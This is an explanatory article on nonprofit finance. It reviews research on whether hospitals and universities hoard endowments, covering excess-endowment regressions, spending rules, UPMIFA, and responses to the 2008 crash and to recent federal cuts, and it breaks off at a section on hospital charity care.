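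*Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay* compares hospitals within the same county. Those with the chief executive on the board had higher prices, operating margins and executive pay. They also had somewhat better quality but provided somewhat less service to low-income patients. Higher margins leave a hospital more money to accumulate. But successful chief executives may be more likely to get a board seat, so the seat may not have caused these differences.

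New York's Nonprofit Revitalization Act, which reduced chief executives' influence over their own pay, offers stronger evidence about cause and effect. *Regulating CEO Pay* (Babenko, Bennett and Sen, 2021) uses data on 14,765 nonprofits from 2009 to 2017 and finds that pay fell by 2 to 3 percent after the change. Chief executives did not work less hard, and donations, volunteering and revenue rose. This suggests that some of them had been using their influence to earn more than the job required, but the amounts were too small to account for much of a large endowment.

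Some evidence also suggests that physicians have influence. Dalton and Warren studied which services California hospitals outsourced and which they controlled themselves. Private nonprofits were especially keen to control services that relied heavily on physicians, while public hospitals focused on controlling services that needed a lot of other labor. Doctors who ran a hospital for their own benefit might well behave this way, but so might a manager who cared about medical quality.

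Pay incentives may also encourage managers to build up a surplus. Lewellen and colleagues found that chief executives' pay at nonprofit hospitals rose with profits but was unrelated to measures of quality or charity care. Core, Guay and Verdi found higher executive pay at nonprofits with excess endowments, which suggests that managers may benefit from savings as well as spending.

### What limits insiders

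Influential staff may still use their influence well. Glaeser notes that many of them share the organization's goals, and that boards can block salaries that are obviously too high. Lewellen and colleagues add that cultural norms may restrain managers, and that people who choose to run nonprofits may care more about the mission than about money. These motives could explain why few managers steal, but they don't necessarily prevent accumulation or excessive spending. Professional pride may lead a doctor to want equipment the hospital would rarely use, and a finance director may regard a growing reserve as a sign of good management.

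Competition for donors restrains a small charity that depends on gifts much more than it does a hospital or a rich university. Donations make up only about 1 percent of revenue at the nonprofit hospitals that Lewellen and colleagues studied, and a rich university can disappoint donors for years before it suffers much.

Robert Maynard Hutchins, who ran the University of Chicago from 1929 to 1951, used the wealth that the Rockefeller family had given the university to pursue his vision of a community of scholars. He closed its successful football program because it distracted from academic work. Glaeser reports that the resulting loss of donations eventually left the university much poorer relative to its rivals.

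## Do nonprofits hold more than they need?

Whether an endowment is too large depends on how much the organization needs, and the simplest estimate of need is a fixed limit. The National Center for Nonprofit Boards recommended holding no more than two years of expenses, and Fisman and Hubbard used this as a rough guide in their study of 4,546 US nonprofits. The median arts organization held 3.6 years of expenses and the median educational organization held 2.4, while the median health organization, usually a hospital, held 0.6. One in ten arts organizations held more than 12.7 years of expenses.

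These figures count everything an organization owns minus its debts, including buildings it could not easily spend. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, counted only cash, savings and securities. The table gives median holdings in years of expenses by both measures, though the two samples cover somewhat different organizations and years.

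| Sector | All assets minus debts (Fisman and Hubbard) | Cash and investments only (Core and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Arts | 3.56 | 1.34 |
| Education | 2.41 | 1.06 |
| Human services | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| Health | 0.63 | 0.24 |

On the narrower measure, the median organization in each of these sectors is below the two-year limit. A fixed limit also treats a theater that depends on a few large gifts the same as a hospital with steady payments from insurers. Researchers have therefore tried to use each organization's circumstances to predict how much it needs, and they count any endowment above that amount as excess.

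### The case for saving and the case against

Fisman and Hubbard predicted that a nonprofit needs a larger reserve if its income fluctuates, it cannot easily borrow, or it cannot cut costs quickly. They expected organizations that spend mostly on wages to need less, because staff are easier to cut than buildings. Across 23 sectors, these three factors explained 43 percent of the differences in typical endowment size. Fluctuating income had the clearest effect, while the effect of borrowing was no longer clear once they accounted for the other two factors.

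Saving also carries a risk, because managers can misuse a large fund more easily than income they need for this year's bills. Fisman and Hubbard give the example of the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii worth $10 billion in 1997, whose trustees steered money into political donations and companies they owned. Managers might also misuse the money legally, by spending it on a pet project or higher salaries.

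Donors must weigh this risk against the value of a reserve. Suppose a donor expects managers to divert a share *s* of whatever a soup kitchen saves. A dollar of savings then buys only 1 − *s* dollars of meals next year. The donor should want the kitchen to save it only if a dollar of meals next year, averaged over good and bad outcomes, is worth at least this many times as much as a dollar of meals now:

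1 / (1 − *s*)

If managers divert a fifth of the savings, next year's meals must be worth 1.25 times as much as today's for saving to be worthwhile. Better supervision reduces that share, which makes a larger fund sensible. A large endowment might therefore indicate that donors have good reason to trust the managers.

### Calculating an excess endowment

Core and colleagues built on this reasoning to predict how many years of expenses each nonprofit would hold. They used regression, a statistical method that finds the formula that best fits the data. Leaving aside adjustments for state, sector and year, their formula is:

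predicted years = 7.34 + 11.56*V* − 0.41 ln *R* − 0.49*D* − 6.75*DV*

Here *V* is the standard deviation of revenue over five years divided by average revenue, which measures how much revenue fluctuates. *R* is this year's revenue in dollars, and ln is the natural logarithm. *D* is 1 if the organization has had debt in the past ten years and 0 otherwise. The formula predicts larger funds for organizations with volatile revenue and smaller funds for those that are big or have borrowed.

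Suppose a charity has revenue and expenses of $20 million a year. The standard deviation of its revenue is $4 million, so *V* is 0.2, and it has a mortgage. The prediction is:

7.34 + 2.31 − 6.89 − 0.49 − 1.35 = 0.92 years

That is about $18.4 million. If the charity holds $60 million, or three years of expenses, its excess endowment is about $41.6 million, or 2.1 years of expenses.

If the same charity had not borrowed in the past ten years, the prediction would rise to 2.76 years and the excess would shrink to about $4.8 million. The model makes the same adjustment for a charity that has never wanted a loan as for one that no bank would lend to. Core and colleagues got similar overall results when they left out borrowing, so this weakness matters more for judging one charity than for comparing thousands.

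### What organizations with excess endowments do

Core and colleagues applied the method to data from the tax returns of 8,727 nonprofits between 1992 and 2001, excluding grant-making foundations. The sample had 41,752 observations, each covering one organization for one year. The median nonprofit held cash and investments worth 47 percent of its other assets, compared with 6.5 percent for companies in an earlier study.

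The researchers considered three explanations for an excess endowment: the organization might be saving to expand, close monitoring might make a large fund safe, or managers might be keeping money for their own benefit.

An organization that is saving to expand should eventually spend the money. Yet of the nonprofits that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 62.2 percent were in the top quarter five years later, compared with 39 percent for companies with excess cash. The nonprofit figure covers only the 923 of 3,034 organizations that still had data after five years.

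Core and colleagues also compared organizations that were still in the top quarter after two years with those that had left it. Relative to organizations outside the top quarter, those that left had increased their program spending by an extra 15.9 percent of total expenses and had invested more in buildings and equipment. Those that stayed showed no significant extra growth in either. Core and colleagues concluded that plans for growth could explain only a minority of excess endowments.

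The comparison is less convincing than it looks because some of the difference in growth comes from how the test sorts organizations. The model measures a fund in years of expenses, so an organization that expands quickly lowers its ratio of funds to expenses and becomes more likely to leave the top quarter.

To test the second explanation, Core and colleagues reasoned that closely monitored organizations should be at least as efficient as others. But organizations in the top quarter devoted 1.77 percentage points less of their spending to programs, and more to administration and fundraising. Their chief executives earned about 8 percent more than those at organizations of similar size in the same state and sector, after an adjustment for donations. Both differences remained when the researchers excluded health care, and they grew to 3.34 percentage points for programs and about 15 percent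 for pay when the researchers counted only unrestricted assets.

Some charities exaggerate their program spending, which could distort the comparison. Core and colleagues therefore looked separately at organizations that received donations but, for no good reason, reported no fundraising costs. Excess endowments were associated with lower program spending both in this group and in the rest of the sample.

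The differences are small compared with the funds themselves. For the invented charity, 1.77 percent of annual spending is $354,000, less than 1 percent of its excess endowment. An 8 percent raise on the median chief executive's pay of $157,500 is about $12,600. Part of the $354,000 could be the ordinary cost of managing investments. Using data from later years, *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds* (Lo, Matveyev and Zeume, 2025) found average fees of 0.65 percent of the fund, which would be about $270,000 on $41.6 million. If charities report such fees as administration, the fees could explain much of the gap without any waste.

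Idle money can do harm even if nobody misuses it. Core and colleagues point out that shareholders can borrow against their shares in a company that holds too much cash. A donor cannot borrow against one charity's endowment to support another, so other charities may lack funds while the money sits unused.

### A replication that partly disagrees

Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, repeated the analysis. They too found that excess endowments were linked to higher pay for chief executives and other managers, but not to growth in program spending. However, organizations with persistent excess endowments did increase their fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, which supports the idea that some were saving to expand.

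Calabrese and Gupta then changed the model to match the theory more closely, and got very different results.

| Outcome for organizations with excess endowments | Core and colleagues | Calabrese and Gupta, revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in program spending | No lasting increase where the excess persisted | Faster |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No increase where the excess persisted | Higher |
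| Program share of spending | Lower | Higher |
| Managers' pay | Higher | Declines |

Calabrese and Gupta conclude that the evidence linking excess endowments to agency problems is weaker than the original study suggested. That seems cautious, since the results for program share and pay changed direction. They reproduced the original finding on pay, so it was not a calculation error. But if a defensible change to the model can reverse that finding, it is weak evidence that managers build up endowments at the mission's expense.

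### How common endowments are

Most nonprofits have no endowment. Lo and colleagues examined tax filings from 374,351 US nonprofits, excluding private foundations, from 2008 to 2020 and found that only 10.6 percent reported one. The share was 70.4 percent for universities and 7.5 percent for religious organizations. Among nonprofits with endowments, the endowment averaged 29.6 percent of total assets, compared with 25.2 percent at universities and 6.3 percent at hospitals. Hospitals can hold large investments outside their endowments, so a small endowment doesn't mean they have few reserves.

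The average endowment was worth $25.6 million, but the median was just over $1 million. *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* notes that many nonprofits operate with no reserves.

The median endowment grew by 3.4 percent a year. Investment returns supplied 94.2 percent of the money coming into the median fund, and new contributions were negligible. This is what one would expect if endowments often grow without anyone deciding to enlarge them.

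Lo and colleagues also found that expenses at organizations with endowments grew 4.0 percentage points a year faster than at others of similar size, while assets grew only 1.6 points faster. The share of spending that went to programs was also 2.7 percentage points higher. These organizations do not appear to save at the expense of their work.

The finding does not directly contradict Core and colleagues, who compared organizations with unusually large funds to the rest, whereas Lo and colleagues compared organizations with any endowment to those with none. A first year's worth of reserves may help a charity expand even if a tenth year's worth adds nothing. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because successful charities attract more endowment gifts and some of the organizations without endowments closed during the period.

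### Less saving where oversight is weak

Fisman and Hubbard did not find that endowments were largest in states with the weakest oversight, as they might be if managers built them up because nobody stopped them. They counted how many of eight legal provisions for oversight each state had, such as subpoena power or a requirement that charities file regular reports. Median endowments ranged from 1.0 to 1.7 years of expenses and did not consistently rise or fall as oversight increased.

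Fisman and Hubbard (2005), in *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, tracked donations over time and found that organizations in states with weak oversight put a smaller share of them into their endowments than those in states with strong oversight. Managers' pay in the weak-oversight states also rose and fell more closely with donations. This is probably because donors who distrust managers want their gifts spent immediately, and managers with little supervision take more of the money as pay.

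Weak oversight therefore seems to lead to less saving, at least from donations. This complicates the argument that large endowments result from poor governance, because poor governance may also keep an endowment small. But the finding is less relevant to hospitals and rich universities, which depend less on new gifts.

According to its abstract on LexBlog, *No Strings Attached* (2026) found no evidence that quasi-endowments reduced the agency problems associated with unrestricted money, even though trustees might be expected to watch money more carefully once they have formally designated it this way. The study measured these problems by program spending and chief executives' pay.

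### What an unexplained surplus can prove

An excess endowment in these studies is a residual, the part of an organization's holdings that the model fails to predict. The model used by Core and colleagues explains about 24 percent of the variation in holdings, so most of the variation ends up in the residual. The average organization in their sample held 2.0 years of expenses, with a standard deviation of 4.4 years. The standard deviation of the residual is therefore about:

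4.36 × √(1 − 0.237) = 3.8 years

The invented charity's excess of 2.1 years is a little over half of that. The excess could easily reflect some need that the model does not measure, so a regulator could not reasonably use it to accuse the charity of hoarding.

Some nonprofits may hold more than they need because their donors want them to. In *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent U.S. Art Museums*, Yermack (2015) found that museums whose donors placed strong restrictions on their gifts kept 45 cents of each additional donated dollar in their endowments, but almost nothing from other sources of cash. These museums also spent relatively less on administration. Their donors' wishes could therefore produce a large and lasting excess. The results for unrestricted assets suggest that donors' restrictions don't explain all of the excess, but a founder's bequest, good investments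 or a wish for independence from government could have similar effects. Any of these effects could last for many years, so the persistence of an excess is weak evidence about its cause.

A model that explains only 24 percent of the variation can still help compare large groups. Random errors in its predictions would tend to hide a link between excess endowments and pay, so they are unlikely to have created one. More seriously, something missing from the model may affect both endowments and pay. A famous old institution, for example, may have a large endowment and also need to pay more for a suitable chief executive.

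The method also uses what nonprofits usually hold as the standard for what they need. The regression's residuals average zero, so some organizations always appear to have too much and others too little. If every nonprofit doubled its endowment and nothing else changed, the predictions would double too, and the same organizations would be in the top quarter. Because the model adjusts for sector, excessive saving by all museums would also count as normal for museums. The method can identify organizations that hold more than their peers, but it cannot show whether nonprofits as a whole hold too much. That requires a separate standard, such as the size of loss a reserve should cover.

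Researchers can learn more about the effects of wealth from changes that an organization did not choose. *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities* (Bulman 2025) compares private colleges with different investment returns. Higher returns led to lasting growth in endowments and more spending on teaching, student services and administration. Colleges offered modestly more generous financial aid, became more selective and rose in the rankings, but they did not enroll more undergraduates. They spent some of the extra money in ways that fit Newhouse's account of managers who seek prestige better than simple hoarding.

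## Spending rules and what happens to payouts in a crisis

Trustees do not choose when markets crash, so their payouts after a crash are better evidence of their priorities than the size of the fund. Trustees who keep the endowment as a buffer can be expected to draw on it more heavily in bad years, while those who value a large fund for its own sake can be expected to protect it by spending less. To distinguish between these motives, a researcher has to know what the university had planned to spend, and most universities plan with a formula.

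### Two formulas

About 75 percent of endowments follow a moving-average rule, according to Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*. The university pays out a fixed percentage, often 5 percent, of the fund's average value over several years, usually three:

payout this year = *p* × (*V*₀ + *V*₁ + *V*₂) / 3

Here *p* is the percentage in the university's policy, *V*₀ is the fund's value at the start of this year, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are its values one and two years earlier.

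Yale uses a weighted rule, often associated with James Tobin, who taught there. It starts from last year's payout and moves part of the way toward a long-term target. Pu (2025), in *Should Universities Smooth Faculty Hiring?*, quotes Yale's current version, which amounts to:

payout this year = (0.8 × last year's payout + 0.2 × *r* × *V*₁) × (1 + *i*)

Here *r* is the long-term spending rate and *i* is inflation. Yale's long-term rate is 5.25 percent, according to *Yale’s endowment, explained* (Yale Daily News). Yale used to adjust its spending faster. In 1999 it gave the previous year's spending a weight of 70 percent and the target 30 percent, with a long-term rate of 5 percent, according to *Yale endowment tops 7 bil after decade of strong growth* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1999).

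Suppose a fund has been worth $1 billion for years and pays out $50 million a year. Just before year 1 it falls by 20 percent to $800 million, and it stays there because returns and gifts cover whatever the university takes out. The payouts below assume no inflation and a rate of 5 percent in both formulas. Each payout rate is that year's payout divided by the fund's value at the start of the year.

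| Year | Moving average: payout | Payout rate | Weighted rule: payout | Payout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $50.0 million | 5.0% | $50.0 million | 5.0% |
| 1 | $46.7 million | 5.8% | $50.0 million | 6.3% |
| 2 | $43.3 million | 5.4% | $48.0 million | 6.0% |
| 3 | $40.0 million | 5.0% | $46.4 million | 5.8% |
| 5 | $40.0 million | 5.0% | $44.1 million | 5.5% |
| 10 | $40.0 million | 5.0% | $41.3 million | 5.2% |

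Under both rules, the payout falls toward $40 million, a cut of 20 percent. The moving average reaches that level in year 3, when the last of the old $1 billion values drops out of the calculation. The weighted rule keeps the payout unchanged in year 1 and then closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year. Over the first five years, it pays the university about $234 million, compared with $210 million under the moving average, and the extra $24 million comes out of a fund that has just shrunk.

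Under either formula, the payout rate jumps after a crash because the payout falls more slowly than the fund. The opposite happens after a boom. According to the National Association of College and University Business Officers (NACUBO), the average rate dropped from 4.8 percent in fiscal 2021 to 4.0 percent in fiscal 2022, after a year of very high returns had raised the funds' opening values. It was back at 4.8 percent by 2024. A change in the payout rate is therefore poor evidence of how generous a nonprofit is unless one also knows its formula.

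Smoothing payouts only delays the loss. If a university draws 40 percent of its budget from its endowment, a lasting 20 percent fall in the endowment eventually cuts the budget by 8 percent. This is why Hansmann objected that such rules make the budget a buffer for the endowment.

The rules are also voluntary, and trustees can vote to depart from them. About a tenth of universities do not tie the payout to the fund's value. Some of these raise last year's payout by a set percentage, and others set a new amount each year. Princeton's trustees choose a percentage each year from a range. According to *A Cautionary Tale?*, by the investment manager TIFF, they raised the top of that range to 5.75 percent in 2006 and 6.25 percent in 2015. In 2015 they argued that fairness between generations required them to spend more.

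### What the law allows

From 1972 the main legal limit on these decisions was the Uniform Management of Institutional Funds Act (UMIFA), a model law that nearly every state adopted in some form. It set a floor for each gift at its "historic dollar value", essentially the amount the donor had given. Trustees could spend growth above the floor if they judged it prudent.

The floor mattered much more for new gifts than for old ones. Suppose a donor gave $10 million shortly before a crash, and the gift grew to $11 million and then fell by 20 percent to $8.8 million. The trustees could not spend growth from the gift until its value rose back above $10 million, although they could generally still spend its dividends and interest. A $1 million gift from 1950 that had grown to $20 million would fall to $16 million in the same crash and still be $15 million above its floor.

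UPMIFA, which the Uniform Law Commission approved in 2006, removed the floor. Unless the donor's written terms forbid it, trustees may now spend as much of a fund as is prudent, even if it is worth less than the original gift. The act tells them to consider seven factors where relevant:

- how long the fund should last and the need to preserve it
- the purposes of the institution and of the fund
- general economic conditions
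- the possible effects of inflation or deflation
- the expected total return on investments
- the institution's other resources
- its investment policy

A board can justify almost any ordinary payout under the seven factors. It could cite economic conditions as a reason to save, or a lack of other resources as a reason to spend.

States may adopt a presumption that spending more than 7 percent of a fund in a year is imprudent, but a university can rebut it with evidence. The 7 percent applies to the fund's average value over at least three years, so a university that normally spends 5 percent of a three-year average could raise its payout by 40 percent without triggering the presumption. After the 20 percent fall in the example, it could spend about $65 million in year 1 instead of $46.7 million.

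UPMIFA sets no minimum spending rate. Trustees who save must still act prudently, but a court will not presume they have saved too much, however low their spending rate. The act also does not restrict quasi-endowment, because it does not define quasi-endowment as an endowment fund.

### The richest universities in 2008

The crash of 2008 came just as most states were replacing the old act. Early estimates put the average loss at 23 percent of endowment value in five months. Conti-Brown (2011), in *Scarcity amidst wealth*, examined the five private universities with the largest endowments: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Princeton and MIT. All still had billions of dollars, yet their responses included budget cuts of up to 15 percent, hundreds of layoffs, salary freezes, halted construction, closed libraries and billions in borrowing.

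Conti-Brown rejects all three explanations that universities and commentators gave. The first was that universities had spent too freely in the boom, but their budgets and endowments over the previous ten years did not support this. The second was that the law prevented them from spending more. The law could hardly have constrained rich universities, whose endowments were old and therefore mostly far above any legal minimum. The third and most plausible was that universities had put their money into private funds that they could not easily sell. Conti-Brown replies that they managed to access even these investments during the crisis.

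He proposes instead that a large endowment had become a status symbol, like a famous library or art museum, and that a university would no more run it down than sell its paintings. He compares endowments to cowboys' belt buckles, which impress people by being big.

This fits what the five universities did, but they may simply have feared a forced sale. Nobody knew in early 2009 how far markets would fall, and selling private investments in a panic usually means accepting a low price. Borrowing avoids such a sale, whether a university wants prestige or only a better price later. To separate these motives, researchers needed many more universities, with leaders who differed in how much they cared about the size of the fund.

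### Evidence that universities protect the fund

Brown and colleagues studied about 200 US universities that grant doctorates, using data from 1987 to 2009. They compared each university with others of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year. For example, they could compare Northwestern's losses and payouts with the University of Chicago's. This removes the effect of anything that hit all such universities at once, such as a recession or a change in state funding. They also adjusted for lasting differences between universities, such as age and prestige.

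A moving-average rule uses values from before the year begins, so a loss during the year should not change that year's payout, but payouts did fall. An investment return of −10 percent went with a payout 8.1 percent lower in the same year, or 10.8 percent lower when compared with organizations of the same type in the same state and year. A return of +10 percent went with a payout only about 1 to 3 percent higher.

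"Lower" here means lower than one would otherwise expect. In the example above, the weighted rule gives a payout rate of 6.3 percent just after the crash. A university that paid out 5.7 percent instead would have raised its rate from 5 percent but still paid less than the rule prescribed.

Brown and colleagues knew the exact payout formula for 69 universities, so they could measure departures from it. When an endowment lost an amount equal to 10 percent of the university's annual budget, the payout rate was about half a percentage point below the rate set by the formula. After gains, payout rates did not clearly depart from the formula.

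UMIFA's floor could have forced some of these cuts. To check, the researchers used past gifts and returns to estimate which gifts had fallen below their original value, then recalculated what each university could legally have paid out. The results hardly changed. If endowments are insurance, universities should also draw more from them when government money falls, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that they did.

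The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the full sample, a loss equal to 10 percent of the budget lowered the payout rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. For a university whose endowment equals one year's budget, such a loss is 10 percent of the fund and cuts the payout by about 3.5 percent, much less than the 8 to 11 percent in the simpler comparison.

### The president's starting point

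University presidents have a good deal of influence over payouts, and they sit on the investment committees of more than two-thirds of endowments. Brown and colleagues suspected that presidents would be reluctant to let the fund fall below what it was worth when they took office, so the researchers looked separately at endowments within 10 percent of that value, which made up 12 percent of the observations.

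When an endowment was near its value at the start of the president's tenure, a loss equal to 10 percent of the budget lowered the payout rate by 0.46 percentage points. For other endowments, the response was not statistically significant. The pattern remained after adjustments for how long the president had served and how much the fund had grown.

This is the best evidence in the study for what the researchers call "endowment hoarding", because a prudent president would have no reason to care what the fund was worth on the day they arrived. But it comes from roughly 240 of about 2,000 observations, and only some of those 240 were years of losses. A university whose fund has barely grown during a president's term may also have other problems, which would make caution more sensible.

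In the year of a loss equal to 10 percent of the budget, universities also had 2.9 percent fewer tenured and tenure-track professors than expected, 6.5 percent fewer support staff, such as secretaries, and 4.3 percent fewer maintenance workers. The number of administrators did not change significantly. The number of professors fell by a further 6.1 percent the next year. In the year of the loss, the number of professors fell by 7.6 percent at universities where the fund was near its value when the president took office, and by 3.4 percent at other universities.

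These effects look too large for lost endowment income alone to explain. At a 5 percent payout rate, an endowment loss equal to 10 percent of a university's budget reduces annual income by only 0.5 percent of that budget. Universities may have overreacted, or those with the worst investment losses may have had other troubles, such as a shortage of cash. *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), an NBER summary of an early draft, noted that universities with more money in hedge funds and private equity tended to make larger cuts, which fits a cash shortage better than hoarding.

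The payout and staffing figures come from the 2012 revision of the working paper. Brown and colleagues report the same pattern in the abstract of their 2014 article. Universities paid out less than their policies called for after losses but not after gains, especially when the endowment was close to its value at the start of the president's tenure. They also cut personnel after losses.

### A re-examination that found no hoarding

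Rosen and Sappington object that the earlier study counted any positive return as a positive shock and any negative return as a negative one. By that definition, a university that kept its whole endowment in a savings certificate paying a guaranteed 3 percent would have a positive shock every year, even though it knew the return in advance. The adjustment for each university's average return helps, but it assumes that trustees in 1995 already knew what they would earn up to 2009.

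The definition also makes the positive and negative observations hard to compare. About 75 percent counted as positive, ranging from mediocre years to superb ones. The negative ones came mainly from two crashes, in 2001–2002 and 2008–2009. If trustees respond only to extreme events, gains would appear to have less effect than losses even if trustees responded equally to extreme gains and extreme losses.

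Rosen and Sappington instead predicted each endowment's value from its values in the previous two years and treated the difference between the predicted and actual values as the shock. They also included colleges that do not grant doctorates. Unexpected changes had no significant effect on payouts in the same year. In the following year, an unexpected 10 percent rise increased payouts by about 13 percent, and an unexpected 10 percent fall reduced them by about as much.

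| | Brown and colleagues | Rosen and Sappington |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | About 200 doctoral universities | 557 universities and colleges in the main test |
| What counts as a shock | The year's investment return, usually scaled by the endowment's share of the budget | The gap between the fund's actual and predicted value |
| Response in the same year | Lower payouts after losses, little change after gains | No significant response to either |
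| Response in the next year | No clear further cut after losses | About equal for gains and losses |
| Conclusion | Universities protect the fund | No evidence of hoarding |

They then tried the original definition of a shock on their larger sample. The difference between gains and losses was no longer statistically significant, so they called the evidence for hoarding "somewhat fragile". However, their test included more types of institution than the original and compared universities across the whole country in each year, without matching them by state and type. The original result could be true of doctoral universities but not of small colleges.

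Their own estimates also have problems. A three-year moving average would pass on only about a third of a shock in the next year, so a 10 percent change in the fund should move payouts by about 3 percent. They found 13 percent, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about 26 percent. With estimates that imprecise, the test could miss a considerably larger effect from losses than from gains. Their measure of a shock also includes unexpected gifts, which may come with instructions to spend.

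Rosen and Sappington conclude that the burden of proof now lies with those who accuse universities of hoarding. That seems fair for universities in general, but less convincing for the narrower claim about presidents, which they did not retest. They also did not find that universities use endowments as insurance. Their results fit trustees who follow the spending formula, which still cuts the budget after a crash.

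Trustees who follow the formula also let the fund keep most of its gains for a while. Bulman studied 201 private colleges and universities from 2003 to 2023 and found that they kept nearly all of their investment returns at first and raised spending in later years. Doubling an endowment eventually raised core spending by 23 percent, or about $15,000 per student.

### Harvard's 2026 accounts

Harvard is a recent test case because it lost federal research money and then had an exceptionally good year in the markets. Its endowment earned 27.1 percent in fiscal 2026, which ended on June 30, and grew by more than $11 billion to nearly $68 billion (Blonigen and Lee, 2026, *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*). The fund paid out $2.6 billion that year, nearly 40 percent of the university's operating revenue. The payout was about 4.6 percent of the fund's value at the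 start of the year and 3.8 percent of its value at the end.

Meanwhile, Harvard cut its spending on salaries and wages by $104 million, or nearly 4 percent, through a hiring freeze, departures and restructuring. Over the summer, after the year had ended, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences eliminated 165 positions. Harvard's finance chief and treasurer wrote that a surplus and a smaller community "sit uneasily together".

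Harvard had a surplus of $100 million on revenue of $6.7 billion. But much of its money is restricted, and the unrestricted funds that support its general operations ran a deficit of $78.7 million.

Harvard could probably have avoided the fall in its wage bill without touching a restricted gift, because the sum needed was so small relative to the endowment. Covering the $104 million would have taken an extra 0.2 percent of the endowment's opening value. At the low end of Tait's estimate, a fifth of endowment income is unrestricted. If the same share of the fund is unrestricted, that part would have grown by about $2.2 billion during the year. At a 5 percent payout rate, the growth alone would support $110 million of spending a year.

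Harvard had reasons not to. Universities start planning each year's budget 12 to 18 months ahead, as Pu explains, and Harvard had just reported an operating loss of $113 million for fiscal 2025. It could not have known that a 27 percent return was coming. SpaceX, for instance, in which it had a $2.2 billion stake, went public only in June 2026, the last month of the fiscal year. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026) describes the surplus as much smaller than the combined effect of reduced federal research support and the endowment tax, which will probably cost about $300 million a year. If the federal money never returns, drawing on reserves may only postpone the cuts.

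Prudence explains the hiring freeze better than the summer's cuts, because by summer Harvard knew roughly how well its investments had done. Cutting the 165 positions may save about $20 million a year, which a fund of $400 million could pay for indefinitely at a 5 percent payout rate. That $400 million is less than 4 percent of the endowment's growth in fiscal 2026, though restrictions would limit which part of the growth could pay for the positions. Harvard had also increased its readily available cash by 25 percent, to $3 billion. Its leaders may have thought the positions unnecessary anyway, but they could hardly say the university couldn't afford them.

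This is not hoarding as Brown and colleagues define it, because Harvard's endowment rose and the accounts do not show a payout below its spending policy. A smoothing formula would also have kept most of the gain in the fund for the first year. At 4.6 percent of the endowment's new value, the payout would be about $3.1 billion, half a billion more than in fiscal 2026. If payouts rise toward that figure over the next few years, Harvard is smoothing, but if they stay near $2.6 billion while markets hold up, hoarding becomes a more plausible explanation.

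### Other universities since the federal cuts

Like Harvard, Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania cut first. Pu notes that Stanford paused staff hiring and Penn reduced PhD admissions by a third. Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally* reports that in the next fiscal year Stanford's investments returned 31.7 percent, leaving it with $61.5 billion, and Penn's endowment returned 27.4 percent and reached $31.1 billion. MIT returned only 10.3 percent, on a fund of $29.2 billion.

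In October 2025, Penn decided to increase PhD admissions again, eight months after cutting them. The quick reversal suggests that the university was waiting to see how bad things would get. A financial buffer could have funded admissions during the wait, and the reversal didn't help the PhD applicants Penn had turned away that spring.

Washington University in St. Louis expected a $7.4 million deficit in fiscal 2026 and announced more than 300 layoffs. Instead, it finished the year with a $112 million surplus, and its endowment grew 37.3 percent to $17.7 billion, according to *WashU reports over $4 billion endowment increase and budget surplus* (Rinke, 2026). The chancellor credited the surplus to the medical campus and to "fiscal discipline", which included the layoffs. The university had also reported a $300 million surplus the year before, but largely because it recorded the full value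 of a $335 million gift that the donor was paying over several years.

A 26 percent return raised Bowdoin College's endowment to $3.6 billion; the median return for colleges and universities was 16.2 percent. The Bowdoin Orient's *Endowment reaches record $3.6 billion after 26 percent return* (2026) reports that the gain will help the next budget but its full effect will take longer. Smoothing rules normally work this way, so a university can follow its own spending policy and still lay people off in a year when its endowment sets a record.

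It is less clear whether steadier spending would produce a better university. Pu found that leading private universities hire more professors when their endowments do well. If a university gets a fifth of its revenue from its endowment, an annual return 5 percentage points higher leads to about 3 percent more new hires that year. Hiring steadily might seem wiser, or even hiring more when rivals are cutting back and good candidates have fewer offers.

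Pu estimated how the timing of hiring affects faculty quality, using the records of assistant professors hired by 21 top sociology departments between 1991 and 2017. Quality was measured by each professor's publications in the six years after hiring. In the main simulation, spreading the same number of hires evenly over the years improved the average department's results by only 1.6 percent. Hiring more when rivals hired less made them 5.3 percent worse, partly because fewer strong candidates were available in those years. Trustees who let hiring follow the endowment may therefore do little damage to the quality of their faculty, at least in sociology. The calculation leaves out the secretaries and maintenance workers who lose their jobs, and the students whom a university does not admit.

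## Hospital reserves and charity care

Universities that cut jobs while their endowments grow can often cite donors' restrictions, but nonprofit hospitals rarely can. Restricted funds made up less than 5 percent of these hospitals' net assets in 2007, according to *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026) puts hospitals' investments at $447 billion in 2022, about half the total value of university endowments in 2023. Hospitals could use this money for charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for patients who cannot afford to pay, but federal tax law does not specify how much they must provide.

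### What hospitals owe for their tax exemption

In 1956 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) expected a tax-exempt hospital to provide as much charity care as its finances allowed, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Federal Tax Benefits for Nonprofit Hospitals*. In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer people, which left fewer patients unable to pay. In 1969 the IRS dropped the charity care requirement and adopted the community benefit standard, under which a hospital must promote the health of a group broad enough to benefit the community.

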